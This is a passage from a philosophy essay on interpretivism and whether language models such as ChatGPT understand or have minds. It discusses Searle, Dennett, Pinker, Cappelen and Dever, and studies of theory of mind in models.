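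Searle can reply that a sentence, whatever its origin, has derived intentionality because people read it and give it a meaning. Natural selection produced brains, but it doesn't read our thoughts. This reply is fair, but it also strengthens the case for the robot. If the robot's inner states guide it through the centuries without anyone reading them, we can't dismiss them as derived just because somebody built it. Searle would have to go back to the Chinese Room, or to the claim that intentional states must at least be able to become conscious. Dennett thought that Searle had confused having meaningful states with being aware of their meaning.

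### Who interprets the interpreter?

Interpretivism faces an obvious objection. An interpreter has to notice what people do, remember it and form beliefs about it, so she must already have a mind. If her mind depends on someone else interpreting her, that person needs an interpreter too, and so on forever.

An interpretivist can answer that a mind depends on how behaviour could be interpreted, not on anyone interpreting it. On this view, a sailor alone on an island believes the tide is coming in, because he moves his boat up the beach and does many other things that fit the belief. Dennett wrote that such patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them".

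This stops the regress, but the interpretivist may still be arguing in a circle. A diary at the bottom of the sea is legible even if nobody will ever read it, but we can't explain what "legible" means without mentioning readers, so legibility would be a poor way to explain what a reader is. Dennett's 1991 account of patterns partly avoids this problem, because the length of a description doesn't depend on anybody's mind. But he also held that how much error to tolerate in exchange for a simpler description depends on an observer's interests, and only something with a mind has interests.

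Davidson could accept the circle because he never tried to define belief and meaning in non-mental terms, only to show how they are connected with each other and with what people do. An interpretivist who hopes to explain how minds arise from mindless matter can't use this defence.

### Is it only a question about a word?

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker wrote that Searle, with the Chinese Room, was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pinker thought that English speakers hesitate to use the word when a case differs too much from the ones they are used to, and that nothing of scientific importance depends on this hesitation.

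Some disputes are only about how to use a word. Once we know exactly how a robot moves its legs, whether it really walks is a question about how to use the word "walk". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they write in the way that people understand quantum mechanics. We can use the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why they are as they are. Someone could accept her whole account of chatbots and still prefer not to call this understanding, and the two might disagree only about the word.

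Searle and Pinker disagree about more than how to use the word "understand". Searle thinks that after we have described everything a program does, there is a further fact about whether the symbols mean anything to the machine. If he is right, that fact doesn't depend on which word we choose, so Pinker can treat the question as verbal only if he has some other reason to reject the further fact. Pinker is not an interpretivist either. He thought that what matters in a brain is that its connections carry out the right information processing, and whether they do so doesn't depend on how we interpret the person's behaviour.

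We can also have good reasons to change how we use a word. People stopped calling whales fish because of what they learned about whales. Block suggested in 1980 that we might have to change our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. If so, a discovery rather than our preference would settle what we should say about the robots.

### Going whole hog

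In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe, desire and wonder about things (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

One argument for attributing a mind to ChatGPT starts from the premise that everyday descriptions of what it does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, are not just metaphors. The next premise is that mental abilities are connected. Someone who answers a question usually knows the answer, anyone who knows something believes it, and anyone who acts on purpose has intentions. On this argument, accepting the everyday descriptions leads step by step to attributing a whole mind to ChatGPT, though the argument leaves consciousness aside.

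Like interpretivists, Cappelen and Dever attribute mental states as a connected whole, but they treat behaviour as evidence that ChatGPT has these states and don't claim that the states consist in being interpretable. People who think there is a fact about understanding apart from interpretation can therefore use their argument. Searle would object to its first step, saying that ChatGPT "answers" a question only in the sense in which a thermostat "perceives" the cold. Everyone agrees that suitable words appear on the screen after a question, but whether this is answering, in a sense that requires knowledge, is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

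*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that traditional philosophical theories of language and mind were built around human beings. It calls Cappelen and Dever's programme interesting and important, but finds that it leaves some questions unexplored. It also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. That is a problem for an argument that begins with how we naturally describe ChatGPT.

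The same paper discusses a doctor who accidentally says something she does not mean. If a doctor writes "left knee" on a chart when she meant the right one, the words still mean the left knee, and a nurse who reads them will prepare the wrong leg. The meaning of words can therefore differ from what a speaker means by them. So one can hold that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful, and can inform or mislead people, without accepting that the chatbot means anything by them.

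### Several interpretations of one model

Interpretivists can disagree about whether a language model understands, because they may disagree about what interpretation requires. For followers of Davidson, a model that has only dealt with text lacks the contact with things that would give its words meaning. Many of the most powerful models now also process images and sound, as Keller and Eisenmann note, and these interpretivists might be more willing to attribute understanding to a model that used a camera to find its way around a kitchen. An interpretivist who cares only about prediction may already find enough of a pattern in the text.

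They may also disagree about which of a model's mistakes matter. Ullman studied the models' mistakes about a transparent bag of popcorn and concluded that what the models had was "probably not Theory-of-Mind". Pi and colleagues attributed many of those mistakes to the models' lack of knowledge about what people can see through. The two interpretations resemble Brown's and Jones's, but here a further test was possible, and it favoured Pi and colleagues' interpretation, at least for those mistakes.

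Charity in interpretation can go too far. Max van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass a well-known test of reasoning about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions. Others have reasonably argued that we should expect theory of mind to take a different form in a language model, but if we excuse every failure in this way, no behaviour could count against attributing theory of mind to the model. Dennett gives the example of claiming that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. We can keep such an interpretation only by inventing more and more to protect it.

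Sometimes there may be no best interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT, asked whether it understood English words, answered yes. Minutes later, it said that Searle's argument applied to systems like itself and that it lacked genuine comprehension. We could interpret it as believing the first answer and repeating philosophy in the second, or the reverse, or as having no belief about the matter. Dennett thought that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He did not conclude that they believe nothing, and ChatGPT's contradictory answers about itself do not show that it had no beliefs about hamburgers.

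Interpretivists may even disagree about whose mind they are describing. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 wrote as an introverted young person who used slang. Attributing that person's tastes and opinions to it helps predict its next message. But someone who wants to predict what it will write under any instructions does better to treat it as something that can play many characters, and to attribute none of their opinions to it. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, so one interpretivist might say that an introverted young person took part in the conversation, and another might deny it.
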